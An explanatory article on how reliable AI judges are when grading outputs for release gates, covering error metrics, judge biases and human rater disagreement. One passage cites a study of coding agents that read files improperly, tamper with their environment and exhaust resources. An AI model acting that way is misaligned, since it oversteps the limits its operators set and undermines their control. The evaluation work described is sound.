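# How reliable AI judges are on quality and on facts, and how to plan release gates around their failures

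## What is a judge-based release gate, and how is a judge's reliability measured?

In AI evaluation, a *judge* is a language model prompted to grade or compare the outputs of another system. Teams that build products on language models use judges because their products change often (a new model, a reworded prompt, a fresh set of documents), and each change can make answers worse in ways that ordinary software tests miss. Those tests check for one predictable output per input, but a chatbot can word a correct answer in many ways. People can read the answers instead, but that takes time and money. A *release gate* is a rule that lets a new version ship only if its test results meet a set standard. When a judge supplies some of those results, its mistakes can let a bad version ship or delay a good one.

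One early result did much to make the method popular. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had six chat models answer 80 open-ended questions, then asked GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better. GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 reversed its choice when the order of the answers was swapped. If both are counted as ties, GPT-4's agreement with people drops to 66%, compared with 63% between people. Agreement also ranged from about 70% when the two models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far stronger. A gate usually compares a product with a slightly changed version, so the lower end of that range is probably the better guide.

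### What a judge receives and returns

The judge's prompt contains the user's question, the answer under test, the criteria and the required format for the verdict. The judge returns a score, a label such as pass or fail, or a choice between two answers, often with a written explanation.

In an invented example that later sections will reuse, an online shop runs a support assistant that answers questions about returns. Its answers must be polite and clear, state the shop's refund deadline (30 days from delivery), and be valid JSON, a text format that other programs can read. A new version of the assistant writes a warm, well-organised reply in valid JSON, but gives the refund deadline as 60 days.

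Politeness and clarity are matters of *semantic quality*, which depends on meaning and taste, so sensible readers may differ over them. The deadline is an *objective fact*, right or wrong whatever the reader prefers. JSON validity needs no judge because a parser can check it. A program can sometimes check the deadline too, but a search for "30 days" would reject a correct reply that says "until 14 June" and accept one that says "the old 30 days no longer apply". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists this brittleness as the main weakness of checks written in code, which are otherwise fast, cheap and reproducible. Its refund example uses a similar split, with a judge grading empathy, clear explanation and whether the answer rests on the retrieved policy, and code confirming that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the refund within a limit.

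In *pointwise* judging, the model grades one output alone, and in *pairwise* judging, it chooses the better of two or declares a tie. In his practitioner guide, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, Eugene Yan recommends pairwise comparison for tone, coherence and persuasiveness, and pointwise grading for objective matters such as faithfulness to a source. In the shop's case, a pairwise judge might pick the better of two replies that promise 60 and 90 days, but neither should ship. Zheng and colleagues note that pointwise grading can miss small differences between answers, and that its scores may shift more than pairwise choices do when the judge model changes.

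The other choice is what to give the judge besides the answer. In *reference-free* judging, the judge has only the criteria and what it learned in training. A *reference answer* is a known correct or model answer for comparison, such as a reply that an experienced support agent wrote. *Source-grounded* judging supplies the document, policy or data that the answer had to respect, which here is the returns policy. Even a short addition can make a large difference. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions, each with the answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When GPT-4 first solved each problem separately and then saw its own solution as a reference, it failed in 3 of 20. GPT-4 could evidently solve problems that it graded wrongly, though the sample is tiny and the model is long out of date.

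### From scores to a decision

A gate has to combine verdicts twice, first within an answer and then across the test set. Within an answer, Anthropic describes three options: a weighted total that must reach a threshold, a rule that every check must pass, or a mixture. The 60-day reply meets two of three requirements, so its politeness is enough for it to pass under an equally weighted average with a 60% threshold, but it fails if every check must pass.

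Most gates compare pass rates across the test set with fixed thresholds, the previous version's rates, or both. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a fixed-threshold gate for a marketing assistant. To ship, a build must pass at least 80% of test cases and 95% of safety tests, cite a source in at least 80% of the answers that need one, and meet further limits on response time and on keeping track of the conversation. The gate rejects a build if any result is below 70% of its target and holds a build with a narrower miss for engineers to examine. Over 38 runs, the gate promoted 36 builds and rejected two, both because only half of the answers that needed a source had one. The assistant had no outside customers yet, so these results cannot show whether the promoted builds would have satisfied them.

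Comparing a new version with a baseline shows whether an edit has broken something that used to work. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tested this by removing key safety constraints from a support-ticket system and comparing the result with the latest accepted version. The share of outputs that followed policy fell by 0.97 on one dataset and 0.93 on the other, and the gate blocked the release in both cases. Few real regressions are this obvious. A subtler edit that skewed ticket routing changed the share by only 0.08 and 0.02, but it also failed the gate.

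Some gates add outcomes beyond ship and block. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for assistants that answer from a company's documents. Its four possible decisions are promote, manual review, block and not evaluable. Checks written in code, such as those for output format, run separately from the judge's scoring. If the judge returns a malformed verdict, the case goes to a person instead of counting as a zero or a pass.

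Program checks and judges can disagree sharply without either being wrong. In a sample of 60 cases, Maiorano found almost no agreement beyond chance between a judge and the gate's own checks. The gate failed answers that were slow or incorrectly routed internally, which nobody could detect from the text alone, while the judge found poor content that the structural checks missed.

### Counting a judge's errors

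To measure a judge, a team needs a *labelled set*, which is a set of outputs with trusted verdicts from experts or programs. When experts disagree, the judge's measured reliability depends on which verdict counts as correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study in which one judge matched at least one expert on 83% of cases but matched the majority of experts on only 51%.

With labels in hand, every verdict falls into one of four cells, which together form the *confusion matrix*.

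| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Good output** | correct pass | false alarm |
| **Bad output** | false pass | correct rejection |

The *false pass rate* is the share of bad outputs that the judge accepts. The *false alarm rate* is the share of good outputs that it rejects. *Raw agreement*, or accuracy, is the share of all verdicts that match the labels. These measures have different denominators, and confusing them leads to many misleading claims about judges.

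Suppose the shop's labelled set holds 95 good answers and 5 bad ones, and the judge passes everything. Raw agreement is 95% and the false alarm rate is zero, but the false pass rate is 100%, which means every bad answer ships.

*Cohen's kappa* exposes this judge by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters assigned verdicts at random but kept their overall pass rates. The labels pass 95% of answers and the judge passes 100%, so $p_e = 0.95 \times 1.00 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.95$. Observed agreement is also 0.95, so kappa is 0, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. If the set held no bad answers, $p_e$ would be 1 and the formula would divide by zero, which is why Zeloni and colleagues report kappa as undefined for such sets.

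Now compare a second invented judge, which catches three of the five bad answers and wrongly rejects five good ones.

| | Passes everything | Catches 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False pass rate | 100% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 5% |
| Raw agreement | 95% | 93% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.43 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.77 |

A team that chose by raw agreement would pick the judge that does nothing.

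Published figures show a similar gap between raw agreement and kappa, although chance does not explain all of it. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges with human verdicts on MT-Bench, the question set from the 2023 study. Raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but their raw figure excludes items that people called ties, while their kappa covers all three verdicts. If chance agreement is about one third, the baseline they use, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 65%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found with ties included. By this estimate, about half of the gap comes from ties.

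### When bad answers are rare

Kappa can also mislead, because it falls when bad answers are rare even if the judge's error rates stay the same. This matters for release gates because a decent product produces few bad answers. With the second judge's two error rates fixed, its kappa is 0.55 when half the answers are bad, 0.43 when 5% are bad, and 0.16 when 1% are bad. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of rule-breaking by coding agents, found this effect with real judges. Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 against human annotators on improper file reading, but −0.01 on tampering with the environment and −0.02 on exhausting resources, two violations that hardly occurred in some of the tasks. The paper attributes such scores largely to that rarity, since raw agreement remained high.

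*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for its skewed validation sets and instead reports raw agreement and two alternative coefficients, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. For a release gate, this can be more misleading than reporting kappa. With two possible verdicts, PABAK equals twice the raw agreement minus one, so the judge that passes everything would score 0.90.

*Balanced accuracy* avoids both problems. It is the average of the share of bad outputs that the judge catches and the share of good outputs that it accepts, which equals one minus the mean of the false pass and false alarm rates. It does not depend on the mix of good and bad outputs. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues for using it as the main measure for choosing a judge, and gives an example from safety testing with 83 violations among 1,000 outputs. One judge missed 20 violations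 and raised 133 false alarms, while another missed 36 and raised 69. The second judge had higher raw agreement (90% to 85%), but the first had higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75).

Their reason is that teams use judges to compare versions. If two versions differ in how often they fail, the difference the judge measures is the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, which is the judge's catch rate minus its false alarm rate. The first judge has a J of 0.61, so it would show a true gap of ten percentage points as about six. Teams can correct pass rates for this shrinkage, as the section on validating a judge explains. In 75% of 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking models, compared with 68% for the judge with the highest raw agreement.

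Balanced accuracy still treats the two error rates as equally serious, but a shop may not. In that case, catching 16 more violations meant 64 more false alarms, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong refund promise costs compared with an hour of review. A team setting a gate therefore needs both rates and the counts behind them, because five bad answers, for example, are too few to estimate a false pass rate with any precision.

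### Judges that return scores

Many judges return a number, say from 0 to 100, instead of a verdict. Researchers often report its *correlation* with human ratings. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how closely their rank orders match. For both, 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. Neither shows whether the judge is too generous. Adding 20 points to every score leaves both correlations unchanged, but it could lift bad responses above a gate's fixed pass mark. Yan's guide recommends yes-or-no verdicts because it is hard to work out from a correlation how many bad responses the judge would catch in production.

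*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a closer measure of the gate's task. It is the probability that a randomly chosen good output scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Zeloni and colleagues used it to test whether judges could detect claims unsupported by the source documents in 1,200 answers. The inexpensive gpt-4.1-nano scored 0.603 and gpt-4o scored 0.783. Every verdict from gpt-4.1-nano was well formed and came with a plausible explanation, so a reader could not have told from its output that it was barely better than guessing. The exact values are somewhat uncertain because the benchmark's labels came from language models calibrated against human annotators.

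AUC summarizes a judge's performance across all possible pass marks, but a gate uses only one. On two of the twelve datasets in that test, gpt-4o had almost the same AUC, 0.800 and 0.802. But at the fixed pass mark of 0.8, its pass-or-fail verdicts correlated with the labels at 0.17 on the first dataset and 0.39 on the second. The judge ranked the answers about equally well in both, but the pass mark suited the second dataset much better.

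### Repeatability and validity

All of these measures compare a judge's verdicts with labels. Teams without labels sometimes run the judge several times on the same outputs and take consistent verdicts as a good sign. This tests *repeatability*, whether the judge gives the same verdict each time, but not *validity*, whether the verdict is right. A judge that wrongly accepts the 60-day reply on every run is perfectly repeatable.

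*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured repeatability and validity (agreement with human ratings) separately on 300 short answers that nine people had also rated. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score on all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated only 0.275 with the human average and ran 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. Qwen2.5-7B repeated its score for 92.3% of the answers and had a correlation of 0.340. The raters agreed closely with one another, so disagreement among them cannot explain the low correlations. Both judges are small, old models, and stronger ones may well do better on validity.

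Norman and colleagues found the same split in a much larger group of judges, including models released in 2026. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability they measured, 0.992. But when it saw each pair of answers in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, while a judge with no position bias would have chosen each position equally often. On JudgeBench, a test whose labels mark objective correctness, its kappa was 0.289, the third lowest of the 21 judges.

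## On which tasks do judges get it right?

In measurements from 2026, AI judges were nearly perfect on some factual tasks and little better than chance on others, and their agreement with people about quality was often modest. These results do not fit well with the common rule of thumb that judges are good at quality and bad at facts.

The measurements come from very different tasks. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used a judge to mark answers to Korean university-entrance mathematics questions against the known answers. *SLR-Eval* (2026) had judges check AI-written reviews of software designs against yes-or-no criteria. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt, 2026) had a judge score replies to beginners' questions, and *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a chatbot that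 explains a university's rules for postponing exams. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 21 judges on 17 collections of paired responses. In one of those collections, *JudgeBench* (2024), one response in each pair is objectively correct, while in another, Arena-Expert, the labels are people's preferences.

| Task | Judge | What the judge saw | Source of the labels | Chance level | Result |
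|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers, Park and colleagues | GPT-5 | Response and known answer | A program that compares whole numbers | 50% or more | 99.31% agreement |
| Software design criteria, *SLR-Eval* | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | Output and yes-or-no criteria | Two human reviewers | Kappa 0 | Kappa 0.74 (0.75 between reviewers) |
| Replies to programming students, Van Mullem and colleagues | A judge with a custom prompt | Reply and an expert's reply | Expert scores from 0 to 5 | Kappa 0 | Weighted kappa 0.655 |
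| Groundedness of policy answers, Farinas and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Answer and retrieved policy text | Three human raters | Kappa 0 | Weighted kappa 0.40 (0.87 between raters) |
| Correctness of policy answers, Farinas and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Answer and retrieved policy text | Three human raters | Kappa 0 | Weighted kappa 0.14 (0.60 between raters) |
| *JudgeBench* pairs, Cao and colleagues | 21 models | Question and two responses | Objective correctness | 50% | 48% to 94% accuracy |
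| Arena-Expert pairs, Cao and colleagues | The same 21 models | Question and two responses | Human preferences | 50% | 47% to 66% accuracy |

These tasks can't be ranked by the numbers in the last column, because accuracy and kappa are on different scales. A coin toss picks the better of two responses half the time, so an accuracy of 62% is only a small improvement on guessing, while a kappa of 0.62 would be respectable. If the better response comes first in half of the pairs, kappa equals twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 93.5% corresponds to a kappa of 0.87, and 62% to 0.24. For the mathematics answers, kappa would be at least 0.96 whether half or nine-tenths of the answers were right.

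Even after conversion, the comparison is rough, because kappa still depends on how common bad outputs are, and the weighted version, which suits graded scales, gives partial credit for near misses. The labels also differ in kind, since mathematics answers are checked against a key while preference labels record what somebody liked.

### Comparing an output with a known answer

Park and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-5, an easy task. It received a response and the known answer, and had to return "Correct" or "Incorrect". It only had to recognise whether the two answers matched, for example that ½ and 0.5 are the same number, without solving the problem or checking the working.

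One test compared the judge with a grading program on questions whose answers are whole numbers. The program extracted a final answer from 70,431 of 95,072 responses, and its verdict matched the judge's on 99.31% of those. Most of the 483 disagreements look like the program's mistakes. When a response clearly marked its final answer or contained nothing else, the two disagreed only 20 times in 44,982. The other 463 disagreements arose when the program had to guess which number in a longer text was the answer, and it often picked an intermediate result. A number taken from the middle of a correct solution will rarely match the answer key, which would also explain why the judge accepted 351 answers that the program rejected but rejected only 132 that the program accepted.

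The test leaves out the quarter of responses that the program could not read and all questions whose answers are fractions or algebraic expressions. Teams most need a judge in these cases. Park and colleagues also report the judge's extra acceptances as 0.50% of all the runs they compared, which is not the judge's false pass rate.

A reference answer helps less when it is a paragraph of advice. Van Mullem and colleagues asked their judge how well a reply covered the teaching points in an expert's reply to the same student. On a scale from 0 to 5, the judge matched the expert's score 55% of the time and came within one point 91.66% of the time. They had used the same 100 replies to refine the judge's prompt, so agreement on new replies may be lower. A one-point error can also change the result at a gate. If the pass mark is 4, a judge that gives a 4 where the expert gave a 3 lets through a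 reply that should have failed.

### Checking an output against specific criteria

Large open-source software projects often debate proposals for major design changes in public before anyone writes the code. In SLR-Eval, an AI agent receives the first draft of one of these proposals, along with the project's code and earlier proposals, and has to find flaws and suggest fixes. The grading criteria come from what the project's experts raised and decided in the debate that followed. SLR-Eval has 1,726 criteria for 58 proposals from projects such as Linux, Python and Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines.

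One Kubernetes criterion is whether the agent proposed removing a particular timeout setting from the public interface. The experts have already decided whether removing it is a good idea, so the judge only has to recognise the proposal in the agent's text, however the agent worded it.

Two people checked 852 criteria in 28 responses, using the same material as the judges. They agreed with each other on 89.6% of the criteria, and a single judge verdict matched a human reviewer's 89.9% of the time. On this task, replacing one reviewer with one judge would change the agreement rate very little.

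*SLR-Eval* normally combines nine verdicts, three from each of three models. On the 763 criteria where both human reviewers agreed, the majority verdict matched theirs 95.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. In all 32 mismatches, the panel failed a criterion that both reviewers had passed. The reviewers' pass rates imply that they both passed about 211 of these criteria, so the panel's false alarm rate was about 15% and its false pass rate was zero. A release gate with these errors would hold up good versions much more often than it released bad ones. These rates leave out the 89 criteria on which the reviewers disagreed, which are presumably the hardest to judge.

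The judges were much better at checking these reviews than at writing them. At the judges' medium effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 0.235 out of 1 as an agent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.139. Yet the three judge models agreed with each other on 91% to 93% of the criteria in the human comparison. A model given the experts' findings can recognise a flaw that it would probably have missed by itself.

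### A policy assistant

The chatbot that Farinas and colleagues tested is the most similar of these systems to the online shop's support assistant. It retrieves passages from policy documents to answer students' questions about postponing exams. Three people scored its answers to 43 questions on groundedness (whether the policy text supports the answer) and correctness, each from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 used the same scale, with three worked examples and the retrieved passages to consult.

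The judge did badly on correctness, matching the human consensus on only 18 of the 43 answers. It was also too generous, with an average score of 1.44 against the raters' 1.24. One likely reason is that the retrieved passages did not always contain the answer. Farinas and colleagues describe giving the judge only those passages, although the benchmark has a handwritten correct answer for every question. In a separate check, retrieval missed the relevant passage for four of the 36 questions that the documents could answer, so missing passages can account for only a few of the 25 mismatches. The human raters also agreed less about correctness than about groundedness, so the standard itself was probably somewhat unclear.

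The groundedness result is more surprising, because the judge had the source text it needed and the raters almost always agreed with each other. The judge matched their consensus on 28 of 39 answers, but kappa was only 0.40. With so few answers, kappa could easily have come out higher or lower. Still, the result suggests that a judge can be unreliable even when it has the source.

Agreement also depended on which version of the chatbot the judge graded. The deployed version used a compressed copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model. When Farinas and colleagues ran the model at full precision through a hosting service, the judge's kappa on correctness rose from 0.14 to 0.46, while its kappa on groundedness hardly changed. The two set-ups differed in several other ways, so compression may not be the cause.

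For a release gate, the comparison between the two versions matters more than either kappa. Human raters scored the full-precision version 0.19 higher on correctness on average, but the gap in the judge's scores was much smaller. A team relying on the judge would have concluded that compression barely reduced correctness. Farinas and colleagues therefore recommend checking compressed models against human raters.

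### Choosing the correct response without an answer key

Much of AI judges' reputation for being bad at facts comes from tests that gave them no known answer to compare responses with. Tan and colleagues designed *JudgeBench* to be a hard test of this kind. They wanted each pair to contain one objectively right response and one objectively wrong response, with no other clues to which was which.

*JudgeBench* samples several responses to each question from the same model and checks them against the known answer. It keeps only the questions with at least one right and one wrong response, then pairs right responses with wrong ones. If the two responses came from different models, a weak model's mistakes might be obvious, or a judge might choose a familiar style over a correct answer. The questions cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

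This method selects questions that the model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others, so they are near the limit of its ability. A judge of similar strength would probably find them difficult too, and in 2024 the judges did. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents*, a 2025 review, reports that even GPT-4o was often only marginally better than random guessing on the 350 pairs, especially when it had to find errors in intermediate steps. Reward models, which developers train to score responses, reached 59% to 64%.

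Those results are now badly out of date. Cao and colleagues tested their judges on 154 held-out *JudgeBench* pairs before adapting any of them to the dataset. Kimi-K3 chose the correct response in 93.5% of pairs, Qwen3.6-27B in 90.9%, Gemma-4-26B-A4B in 89.6%, and three other judges in 88.3%. With so few pairs, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so these scores don't reliably rank the leading judges.

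Other judges were far behind. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 71.4%, Llama-4-Scout scored 59.7%, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B scored 50.6%, about the same as guessing. Larger models were not reliably more accurate. Qwen3.5-4B, with 4 billion parameters, scored 81.2%, about ten points more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. Some of these gaps may come from formatting, because Cao and colleagues counted a verdict as an error whenever their program could not read it.

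The 2024 and 2026 figures are not strictly comparable. The original study showed each pair in both orders, whereas Cao and colleagues collected overall verdicts in one order only. They also screened their collection beforehand with Qwen3.5-27B, one of the judges they tested. *JudgeBench* draws on existing datasets, so newer models may have been trained on some of its questions. Still, these differences probably cannot explain a rise from near 50% to near 90%. The 2026 test left out the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it does not show the best that judges can do.

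### The same judges on human preferences

Arena-Expert tests how often the same judges agree with human preferences. Its labels come from LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. On the 449 pairs in the test set, 16 of the 21 judges agreed with the human vote between 59% and 66% of the time. Kimi-K3, the best judge on *JudgeBench*, agreed only 59.0% of the time.

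Judges that were better at finding the correct response were only slightly better at matching preferences on Arena-Expert. Ten judges scored above 80% on *JudgeBench*, with an average of 87%, and seven others scored between 59% and 72%, with an average of 65%. On Arena-Expert, the same two groups averaged 62% and 60%. The remaining four judges were close to chance on *JudgeBench* and did no better on preferences.

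This does not mean that the judges were wrong in 40% of the pairs, because each label records only one person's preference. If two answers are both good, one person may prefer the shorter and another the more detailed. Judges also differ in how much weight they give to such qualities (see the next section). A low score could come from poor judgement, different priorities or labels that another voter would have reversed, and the percentage alone doesn't distinguish between them.

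### Three conditions for a reliable verdict

The strongest agreement is on a factual task, and the best judges are much better at finding the correct response than at predicting what people prefer. Several of these results therefore contradict the idea that judges are good at quality and bad at facts. Three conditions fit the results better: whether the judge is given the standard, whether it could solve the task itself, and whether people agree on the standard.

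Suppose a judge is checking a reply from the shop's assistant, and the judge's prompt includes the sentence "Refunds are available for 30 days from delivery." The judge then only has to compare the reply with that sentence, much as GPT-5 compared mathematics answers with a key. Without the policy, even a very capable judge cannot check the deadline, because the shop could have chosen 14, 30 or 60 days.

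Now suppose a customer asks how much they will get back after returning two of five discounted items, and the judge sees the prices and the refund rule but no worked answer. To grade the reply, the judge has to do the calculation itself or at least find any error in the reply's calculation. This is closer to *JudgeBench*, where results depend heavily on the choice of judge, and a team could choose one by testing candidates on similar calculations. A later section explains more precisely how a judge's accuracy depends on its competence.

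If the shop's managers disagree about whether a reply's tone is warm or gushing, a stronger model won't resolve that, and the judge can only learn to match one manager's view. They would do better to agree on narrower criteria first, such as whether the reply apologises for a late delivery. The judge's task would then be more like the one in *SLR-Eval*, where people and judges mostly agreed.

These conditions make a reliable verdict more likely but don't guarantee one. The groundedness result is one counterexample, and the tests by Cao and colleagues include another. IF-RewardBench tests whether a judge can tell which of two responses better follows the user's instructions, which the judge can read for itself. The 21 judges averaged only 54.7% on its 202 test pairs, and the best, Kimi-K3, reached 73.8%. One possible reason is that some instructions, such as an exact word count or a banned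 phrase, are easy to read but tedious to check. A few lines of code would check those more dependably than any of these judges.

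## Why do judges and people disagree about quality?

AI judges disagree with one another and with people about which qualities matter most, and about which reply has more of a given quality. Suppose two managers at the online shop compare two polite, correct replies to a customer. One reply gives the refund steps in two sentences, while the other explains each step. The managers may agree that the longer reply is more detailed but disagree about whether detail matters more than brevity. They may also disagree about which reply is clearer. A written statement of priorities could settle only the first disagreement.

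### Perception and prioritization

In their study of 21 judges, Cao and colleagues distinguish *perception*, a judge's view of which response has more of some attribute, such as clarity or detail, from *prioritization*, how much each attribute counts towards the overall verdict. For each of 50,013 pairs of responses, they asked every judge which response was better. In separate requests, they asked which had more of each of 87 attributes, from factual accuracy to humour, and showed each pair in both orders.

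Judges often disagreed about which response was better but agreed about how the two compared on individual attributes. In one pair about home workouts, 8 judges preferred the first response and 11 preferred the second. Yet all 19 found the second more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently found the first more insightful. Across the collection, judges that preferred different responses agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% for judges that preferred the same response.

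The 85.9% figure overstates agreement. It leaves out two small judges that usually chose whichever response came second, and it counts a comparison only if each judge gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the responses were swapped. Just 22% of comparisons met that condition. When each judge reads each pair only once, agreement falls to 69.5%, compared with 50% by chance. If unclear or inconsistent answers count as a third category, judges agree slightly less about attributes than about winners (kappa 0.43 against 0.49). They seem to agree on obvious differences, but they often disagree about whether there is a difference at all.

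Across all 21 judges, those that chose different winners agreed 91.5% of the time about which response was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time about which was more factually accurate. When two judges give opposite answers about accuracy, at least one is wrong, so some apparent differences in taste must be factual mistakes. The 64.2% figure probably understates how often judges agree about accuracy overall, because judges tend to reject responses they think are inaccurate, which makes disputes about accuracy more common when they choose different winners.

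To measure prioritization, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{judge prefers A}) = \sigma(b + w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87})$$

Each $d$ is +1 if the judge consistently found more of that attribute in response A, −1 if it consistently found more in B, and 0 otherwise. The weights $w$ show how strongly each attribute predicts the verdict, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. Each judge's weights were similar when fitted on different halves of the data, but they varied between judges, whose weights had an average correlation of 0.61. Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions more than correctness, and Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy more than correctness. When two judges both gave consistent judgments on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5% of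 the time.

If priorities cause disagreement, changing them should reduce it. For each dataset, Cao and colleagues learned new weights from its reference labels (mostly human preferences, with some AI preferences and benchmark answers) without changing the attribute judgments. Average agreement with the labels on held-out pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and every judge improved. The average gain was 5.5 percentage points, or 4.0 without one dataset that had unusually obvious differences in style. The reweighted judges still disagreed with 28% of the labels. Differences in perception, inconsistent labels and priorities that change from question to question could all contribute to the remaining disagreement.

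People may differ more than judges do in how they perceive the same responses. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then choose an overall winner. The paper applies a strict rule under which a response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and no worse on any other. The rule contradicted a person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that person's own criterion ratings, and in 28.8% when it used the average ratings of the other three people.

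That gap may overstate how differently people see the responses. Someone who already has a favourite may adjust their criterion ratings to fit, which would make their own ratings look unusually predictive. A small human study by Cao and colleagues also suggests that people see responses more similarly than the gap implies. On 21 disputed pairs, seven people agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of overall choices. However, the researchers had picked pairs whose differences were easy to inspect.

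### Which people?

A judge's agreement with humans also depends on who the humans are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, tested this with SummEval, which contains 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary on four qualities, using the same instructions. Narayanan had Qwen2.5-32B rate the summaries too, then correlated its ratings with each group's average.

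| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge looks fairly good when measured against the experts' labels but useless against the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so careless, random rating is unlikely to explain the difference. A weak judge is also an unlikely explanation, because the experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. As the judge grew from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd never exceeded about 0.05.

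The experts and the crowd seem to have rated different things. Which system wrote the summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' average ratings, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, which is no more than chance would produce. The crowd's ratings depended more on which article the summary was about. Narayanan could not establish why. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, so the rating procedure may matter as much as their expertise.

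The crowd's ratings carried almost no information about which system had written a summary, so they would be of little use in a release gate, which has to tell one version of a system from another. A team could not have discovered this problem by checking whether the crowdworkers agreed with one another. These results do not prove that the experts were right.

Averages can also hide disagreement within a group. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that human raters reached only partial or low consensus on more than a third of the items in three benchmarks, whichever criterion they were rating.

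### When judges agree with one another

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about relying on agreement between several AI judges when expert labels are hard to get. In the study, GPT-5.4 analysed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three AI judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) then scored how comprehensively each analysis covered the four steps of the legal test, compared with the court's own reasoning.

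The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa, but also handles several raters and graded scales. Alpha was 0.41 among the judges and only 0.09 among the students. Yet the judges' scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges' consistency reflects a pattern that models share rather than human judgement.

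The students disagreed less than an alpha of 0.09 suggests. Their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but most of the scores were high, which lowers alpha much as rare bad answers lower kappa. By the usual formulas for noisy ratings, even a perfect judge would correlate at only about 0.5 with the average of three raters whose alpha was this low. On conciseness, the judges were no more consistent than the students (0.08 against 0.11). When Raina and colleagues compared three prompts for producing the analyses, every student and every judge ranked them in the same order, and that comparison is closer to a release decision than the individual scores are.

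*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found a similar gap in a larger set of 2,430 response pairs about community health. Judges agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.445, but with people at 0.128. When several judges prefer the same reply, they may share the same bias.

### When more than one rating is defensible

Sometimes a single rater would accept more than one rating. Suppose a manager has to say whether "As your confirmation email states, we cannot refund this" is rude. The manager might find both yes and no reasonable, depending on what counts as rude. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

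Most labelled sets use *forced choice*, which makes each rater pick a single answer. If ten managers split evenly on whether the refund reply is rude, each side may firmly believe its answer, or all ten may find both answers acceptable and pick one arbitrarily. The votes are the same in either case. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot reveal which answers raters would have accepted unless the instructions cover what to do when more than one seems acceptable, for example with a clearly defined "maybe" option.

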